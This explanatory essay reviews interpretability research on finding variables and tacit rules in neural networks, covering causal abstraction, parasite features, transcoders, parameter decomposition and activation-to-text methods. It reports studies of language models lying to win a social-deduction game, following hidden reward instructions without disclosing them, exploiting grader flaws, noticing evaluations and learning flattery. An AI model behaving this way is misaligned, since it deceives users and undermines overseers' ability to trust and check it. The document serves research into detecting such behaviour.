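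In trained networks, variables rarely sit in a few convenient neurons. Researchers therefore first apply a reversible mapping $\phi$, which describes the same activations with different coordinates. They replace some of the new coordinates and map the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{base}}) \text{ with some coordinates taken from } \phi(h_{\text{source}})\big).$$

Here $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$ are the activations from the two runs. Researchers usually train $\phi$ so that the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's, then test $\phi$ on other examples. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier study of a network trained on the task with pairs. Rotating the activations in one layer revealed the two variables, which did not correspond directly to the network's neurons.

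A network can match an algorithm under interventions without having a separate place for each of the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that locating the variables requires a stricter form of abstraction, which assigns each one its own part of the network.

### When the mapping does the work

The result can depend on the choice of mappings. In the look-up network, a non-linear mapping could relabel the 16 patterns of activity with two coordinates, one for whether the first two objects match and one for everything else. Swapping the first coordinate would then activate the unit for a different input, a unit whose output is already correct. The network would pass the test for a variable it doesn't have, because the mapping would compute whether the objects match.

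Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible mapping between activations and an algorithm's variables is allowed, a network that solves a task counts as an implementation of every algorithm for that task. The main further assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to every answer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly, the result holds because a flexible enough mapping can recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and produce activations that lead to the required answer.

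They also found such mappings in practice. In one task, the model reads about two people, one of whom gives something away, and must name the other. The algorithm they tested has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With non-linear mappings, language models with random weights matched this algorithm in 100% of test cases, although they could not do the task. However, the mapping did badly on test sentences with names that were not in its training sentences.

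One reply is to allow only linear mappings. This works for the look-up network because, after a linear swap, its score is the sum of one part that depends on the first input and one that depends on the second. No such sum can express the correct rule, which depends on whether a match in one input agrees with a match in the other. In one of the language models, linear mappings also tracked the model's ability more closely during training. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not formally explain why it favours linear mappings, and these sometimes did better than the model.

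Linear mappings can fail too. Suppose a model has the inert gender neuron from *Parasite Features* and another direction for grammatical number, which is −0.5 for a singular subject and positive for a plural one (the numbers here are invented). On these two directions, "the man" is at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" is at (1, −0.5). Copying only the position along the diagonal between the two directions from "the woman" to "the man" adds 1 to both values for "the man". This gives (0, 0.5), so the model continues with "are" instead of "is". The mapping has merely connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to another that changes the output, and Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. A researcher who missed this might conclude that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural.

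They found a more plausible example in Llama 3.1-8B. In addition problems, a variable for carrying a one should change the answer by 10, so removing the carry from 27 + 64 should give 81. Earlier researchers had not found this variable with rotations, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping seemed to succeed. Three results suggest that it had found a parasite feature:

- Removing the two dimensions the mapping used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.
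- The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In a control case with real agreement between subjects and verbs, the two could line up.
- The same separation between sums could also change the answer by amounts other than 10.

The first result is the weakest, since models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The third is hard to reconcile with a genuine carry.

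Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem differently. They accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, under any mapping that passes the test, but they want an explanation to predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, a child who uses the two-stage algorithm with shapes and faces should also manage with arrows once they can tell up from down. The mapping that failed with new names explains little by this standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to match the activations at each layer as well as the final answers.

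These replies don't single out one correct set of mappings, so whether a variable seems to be missing depends on which mappings researchers allow. If they allow every mapping, they can find almost any variable and nothing will look tacit, but if they allow only single neurons, much of what a network represents will seem to be missing. Researchers who claim that a network has no variable for the reason for its behaviour should therefore state which forms of variable they looked for.

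### When deception features stay silent

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (*The Secret Agenda*, 2025) used existing dictionaries of features to look for deception. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret teams. The model plays the Fascist Leader and wins if the others elect it president. It receives a transcript of five rounds and part of a sixth, and two players ask it directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying but nobody enforces them, and the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win.

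All 38 models lied at least once, though some had only two trials. DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined Gemma 2 with a dictionary whose features had automatically generated labels. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, and only a feature about secrecy was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they adjusted more than 100 deception-related features, but the model went on lying, even though the same method could stop it from mentioning bananas.

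The deception may be tacit, but poor labels would produce the same result. A feature labelled "deception and betrayal" may mark stories about betrayal and play no part in telling a lie. One reader of *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* drew a similar distinction between features that researchers find by local statistics and features they find by their effect on the whole computation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the labelled features would be inactive 90% of the time if the deception were tacit and 80% of the time if the labels were poor. If the two explanations started out equally likely, finding the features inactive would raise the probability of tacit deception from 50% to 53%. DeLeeuw and colleagues allow that the labels may be poor, or that the computation may be distributed in a way current methods can't detect at the level of features. The dictionary might also have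 missed the relevant state, or the model might have treated the lie as an ordinary move in a game.

Some other models' written reasoning contained an explicit plan to lie. Gemini 2.5 Pro's, for example, included the line "since the system can't verify, you can lie". This makes the game a poor example of deception without a recorded plan, though it doesn't show what happened inside Gemma or Llama.

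In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information. They ignored the feature labels and compared the features' average activity, which differed between prompts that led to a trade and prompts the model refused. However, the most distinctive features in a smaller model concerned topics such as securities regulation and trade execution, so they may reflect the wording of the prompts more than the decision.

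A better comparison would use two versions of the game that differ only in the model's secret role, so that "I am a Liberal" is true in one and false in the other. A direction that distinguished the two versions might represent the role rather than the lie, so a third version should give the Fascist Leader a reason to admit its role. If a direction was active only during the lies, and changing it made the model tell the truth in other games too, that would be good evidence of a variable for deception. If researchers found no such direction, all four explanations would still be possible, but poor labels could be ruled out as a reason for the failure.

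### Networks with a known answer

The most useful test would be to try these methods on networks built to compute something tacitly. The builders would know which variables were missing, so they could count how often a method falsely detected one.

Some simple networks lack the variable in question. Neither a Hopfield network nor von Oswald and colleagues' constructed attention layer has a state that represents the quantity it lowers, and the look-up network never computes whether a pair matches. The extra gender neuron and the language models with random weights instead test whether a method reports a variable that the network doesn't use. These examples are either very small or test only for false discoveries, so they can't show how often a method would overlook a real variable in a large model, or whether it could recognise tacit deception.

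A fuller test would use pairs of larger networks that behave the same way, one with a certain variable and one without. Researchers would have to tell which was which without knowing how either was built. The network without the variable would be hard to make. One could train a network until a probe no longer found the variable, but the network might learn to store it in a form the probe couldn't read, so the builder couldn't be sure the variable was gone. Writing the weights by hand, as in the look-up network, would be safer, but nobody knows how to do that for a capable language model.

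## Methods for computations that have no variable to read

Researchers can sometimes explain a computation that has no variable for its rule. In the Sokoban network, they read the weights that connect neighbouring squares and worked out from them how paths grow. Few networks have weights laid out so conveniently, so the methods below are meant for less orderly networks, mainly language models.

### Why a model looks where it looks

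In a language model, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The attribution graphs introduced in *Circuit Tracing* fix the heads' attention weights at the values they had on the prompt. This makes it easy to calculate how one feature affects another, but the resulting graph shows only what information moved and omits why each head attended to the tokens it did.

In an example from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced its answer, "B", to the letter B in the question, but this doesn't explain why the model attended to that letter and not to A.

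Their extension starts from the score a head gives each earlier token before it turns the scores into attention weights. If $h_q$ is the list of activations at the token that is looking, $h_k$ the list at the token it might look at, and $W$ a matrix of the head's weights, the score is $h_q^\top W h_k$. A sparse autoencoder approximates each list as a sum of features, so the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

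$$h_q^\top W h_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (d_i^\top W d_j).$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of the features at the two tokens, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their directions. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each link in the graph, so they know which heads' scores to examine.

In the question about the war, the important heads responded to a feature that marks correct answers, which was active on "1945". The researchers tested this by weakening the feature on option B and strengthening it on another option. The reason was therefore held in an ordinary variable that the original graph had left out.

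Another example looks more like tacit computation. When the model had to say whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attended from the colour back to "banana" if the two fitted together, and others did so if they clashed. The first group led to a feature for plausible properties and the answer "Yes", and the second to a feature for discordant statements and the answer "No". When the researchers weakened "yellow" and strengthened "red" in the input to these heads' scores, the answer changed to "No". They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with "yellow", but found no clear evidence that it did.

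"Yellow", "banana" and the verdict all have features, but the rule that yellow goes with bananas appears in the formula only as $d_i^\top W d_j$. This term depends only on the head's weights and the two directions, so it is the same for every prompt, like the weight $w$ that made the imagined chess network favour early queen moves. The same heads also helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, so they seem to apply a fairly general test of whether two things fit. Alternatively, the feature called "banana" may already carry information about colour, in which case the heads would be comparing two colours.

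A token's attention weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. With two tokens, one with a score of 2 gets 88% of the attention if the other scores 0, but only 5% if the other scores 5. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the score for every token, but they have to look for important competing tokens by hand. Heads can also compensate for one another. In one case, the researchers had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to change the model's behaviour, but on fewer than half as many when they prevented the other heads from adjusting.

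*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also present methods for explaining where attention heads look, using small sets of directions that tokens share. All three approaches suit tacit rules about which things belong together, because a head can apply such a rule by matching two tokens.

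### Replacements that compute something else

An attribution graph describes the dictionaries of features, usually called transcoders, that replace parts of the network. Transcoders could give the right output by a different mechanism from the network's.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can happen. His network takes a list of numbers and removes their minus signs, using two neurons for each number:

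$$y_i = \max(0, x_i) + \max(0, -x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random lists learned nearly the same neurons as the original network. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once, although the original network treats the list like any other. Training rewards a transcoder for using few features, and on this list one feature could replace three.

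The difference shows up when the input changes slightly. Suppose the extra feature's activation is $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, and the feature adds that amount to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated list, the feature gives 1, 1, 1, which is correct. If $x_1$ rises to 1.1, the network gives 1.1, 1, 1, but the feature alone gives 1.1, 1.1, 1.1. Olah therefore trained the transcoder to match both the network's outputs and how they respond to small input changes, and the extra feature disappeared. He calls the work very preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition blurs these responses.

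Besides introducing a variable that the original model lacks, as Olah's transcoder did, a replacement can omit one that the model uses. Cross-layer transcoders can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows, in a toy model that computes with true and false values, that they can replace a computation with several steps by a sum of one-step computations. The replacement behaves the same as the original but lacks its intermediate steps.

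This makes the shortcut from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku harder to interpret. It may be a real route around "Texas", or the replacement may have merged two steps. The experiments that changed "Texas" in the model itself don't have this problem, so they are better evidence about the intermediate step than the graph's shape is.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Dictionaries of features describe activations, and the features that explain the activations may not be the ones the network uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the research group Apollo Research, argues that methods which study activations in isolation are likely to find "features of the activations" rather than features of the model. In the network with three colours and three shapes, the natural unit is "red" if later layers respond to red whatever the shape, and "red square" if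 they respond only to particular combinations. The activations could be the same in both cases. In a discussion of the post, a critic suggested that the argument was not decisive, and the reply conceded this.

Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where each part reads the activations along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$, and $\Delta$ is a remainder that training keeps small. In the imagined chess network, one part could read the stage of the game and write to the score for a queen move. Such a part would be the tacit rule about the queen, in a form that researchers could examine and change.

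A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so the method also requires that each input needs only a few parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) train a second network to estimate the importance $g_c$ of each part on each token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (fully needed). They then multiply every part by a number between its $g_c$ and 1, and require the model's output to stay about the same whichever numbers they choose.

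This is stricter than switching off all the unneeded parts together. Suppose two parts add 5 and −5 to the same score. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so the method has to count both as needed. There are too many combinations to try them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues train on random ones and on ones chosen to damage the output.

Researchers had used earlier versions mainly on toy models, where the method found mechanisms they already knew were there, and on a single layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. In the first version, each part was as large as the whole network, so a thousand parts took a thousand times the memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced the simpler parts, each confined to one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, leaving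 out the tables that turn tokens into activations and back. They found about 10,000 active parts, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token.

Many of the parts have understandable roles, including in attention layers, where one part often spans several heads. The researchers also used their understanding of some parts to rewrite by hand how the model predicts emotions. But the decomposition loses a good deal:

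| Parts in use | Prediction loss | Share of the original training compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with any importance | 2.94 | 12% |

With only the needed parts, the model performs about as well as it did after 12% of its training. An explanation based on those parts could therefore miss much of what the model learned later. The decomposition also fails the strict requirement. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the model's predictions had diverged from the original by 0.83, where 0 means identical, and after 160 steps by 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such a search would be desirable, but these results mean that many parts could have been wrongly classed as unneeded.

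Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed larger models by working on one matrix at a time. The largest was Qwen-3-8B, which has over 100 times as many weights as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed completely. They pair each part of the matrix with an activation feature that switches it on or off, and train the parts to reproduce that matrix's output rather than the whole model's. For one matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a language model was given four examples on which one part was active and one on which another part was active, and asked to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time with their parts and 20% of the time with parts from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which is no better than guessing.

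This is progress on scale, but pairing parts with features may make tacit rules harder to find, because a rule that applies whatever the input has no particular feature to switch it on. In a forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant suggested a related weakness in Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which would struggle to separate several mechanisms in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. A general tendency to agree with users might be one such mechanism.

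Parameter decomposition therefore seems best for rules that a network executes only in certain situations, such as the rule for where a push moves a box. It would help less with the Sokoban network's tendency to choose short routes. That tendency comes from the time it takes paths to grow, so no single part of the weights would contain it.

Researchers can also train a network so that its weights are easier to read. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which almost all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. One model had to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single from double ones. A later attention head used the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's output. The researchers could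 trace the whole computation through a handful of connections, including those that carry out the rule.

Barez and colleagues classify weight-sparse training as interpretability by design. The method requires training a new model, and sparse models are much more expensive to train than ordinary models of similar ability. The new model may do a task differently from the model that people want to understand. The method is therefore most useful for finding out how a network could execute a rule, and for building networks whose tacit rules researchers can check.

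### Turning activations into text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another's activations in words. The describing model receives the activations from one layer at one token and writes a few short paragraphs. A third model is trained to reconstruct the activations from this text alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. The describing model and the third model both start as copies of the model under study, and first learn from summaries of ordinary text so that the descriptions are readable from the start.

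The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The two models might have developed a code, in which case the descriptions may not mean what they appear to. But paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

The researchers also changed the model's behaviour by editing descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyme about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the descriptions suggested it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and turned both descriptions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two sets of activations to the model's own changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

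A stricter test used an edit that did not mention the answer. The user asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions offered a reward for even numbers, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adjusted the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This suggests that the model represents the reward and that this representation affects its choice, as a reason variable would. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

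Descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text. Broad themes are more reliable, especially if they recur over several tokens, and researchers can check them using other methods. In one case, a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, but Opus 4.6 reported 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

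Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the method cannot yet reveal the algorithms a model implements. The imagined chess network shows why. Changing its weight $w$ from 1 to −1 would make it avoid early queen moves, but the layer containing $e$, the activation for the stage of the game, would have the same activations in every position, so a description of that layer would have to stay the same even though the rule had reversed.

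Descriptions of the next layer would change, because its activations include the score for the queen move. Someone who read many of these descriptions might guess the rule. But they would be inferring it from its effects, much as they could by watching the network play, and several rules might produce the same scores.

One complication is that the describing model starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it might be able to describe a rule using information in its own weights. The researchers tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the model that graded its answers. Its training text included a made-up academic paper about these flaws. The descriptions sometimes named the paper, although the text used to train the describing model did not include it. The descriptions also helped AI agents find the cause of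 the misbehaviour without access to the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that learning to write the descriptions brought out knowledge already in the copied weights. But this model had learned about the flaws from text. A describing model would probably be less able to state a rule that the original model had learned only by practice. Descriptions of activations are therefore most useful for checking whether a reason that seems tacit is actually explicit but unmentioned.

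### Recognising an ability without explaining it

Researchers may be able to tell when a mechanism is running even if it is too complicated to understand. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* suggests this as a fallback for abilities that contribute to strategic deception, such as keeping track of what a user believes. Researchers would collect many cases in which a model uses the ability and many in which it doesn't, then train a classifier on the model's activations to tell the two apart. The classifier can rely on side effects, as a smoke detector does, so it doesn't need to find a variable that the model itself uses.

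The essay makes this proposal without testing it. One difficulty is to find out when a model is using an ability that leaves no trace in its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used their descriptions to detect whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They could not observe the suspicion directly, so they changed things that should make it stronger or weaker:

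- They compared tests with ordinary use. Their measure flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test. It flagged 4% of conversations from ordinary programming work.
- They adjusted the model's activations towards or away from awareness of being tested, and the measure rose or fell accordingly.
- They rewrote test questions to be more realistic, and the measure fell or stayed the same.

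The same sort of check could be used on a classifier for tracking a user's beliefs. The classifier should respond more often when the user is confused about something that matters to the answer, and less often when the task involves no user.

A classifier that relies on side effects can fail when a model does the same thing in another way. For example, the AI in Soares's story, which represented its human reviewers as points on an abstract graph, might not set off a classifier trained on ordinary reasoning about people. Researchers also can't tell from an alarm what the model is using the ability for. The approach makes most sense for a tacit ability that a model uses often and harmlessly, because researchers can then collect enough examples.

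### Reasons in the training history

The reason for some behaviour, such as flattery that a model learned from people's ratings, was never in the model. Researchers can use training-data attribution to look for the training examples that made a behaviour more likely.

One method that Barez and colleagues review, called TracIn, follows the steps of training. Let $L_z$ be the loss on a training example $z$, and $L_q$ the loss on the behaviour to be explained, which is low when the model is likely to produce it. A training step of size $\eta$ on $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla L_z$, which lowers $L_q$ by about $\eta\, \nabla L_q \cdot \nabla L_z$. Adding this up over every step $t$ that used $z$ gives the example's influence:

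$$I(z, q) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L_q(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla L_z(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the weights at that step. The influence is positive if the example made the behaviour more likely.

Suppose 3,000 ratings favoured flattery and 2,000 went against it. Each of the 3,000 lowered the loss on a flattering answer by 0.001, and each of the 2,000 raised it by the same amount, for a net reduction of 1. No single rating explains much, and a list of the ten most influential ones would probably look unremarkable. The reason for the flattery becomes clear only when someone notices what the 3,000 have in common.

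In a large model, each gradient has one entry for every weight, so researchers have to approximate the influence of training examples or calculate it at only a few points in training. A method that needs less computation searches the training text for passages that match the model's output word for word. It would miss cases such as emergent misalignment, where the behaviour looks nothing like the training examples.

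Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that the training process is fully observable because researchers can record every weight and gradient. They think the main obstacle to understanding it is its complexity. But outside researchers, unlike those who train the model, usually lack the full training data and the weights from earlier stages.

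A hypothesis about the model can make the search much easier. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the answer, often before the message contained any plausible clue. This led them to suspect that in some training examples someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples. Retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

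In this case, the model did represent a reason for its answer, that the user was really a Russian speaker. But the activations did not explain why the model inferred this so readily or why it then answered in Russian. The faulty examples explained both, because in them an English question had come from someone writing in another language.

Training history is most useful for tacit tendencies with free-floating rationales, such as flattery. It cannot replace an account of the mechanism, because two networks can learn different ways of doing the same task from the same data.
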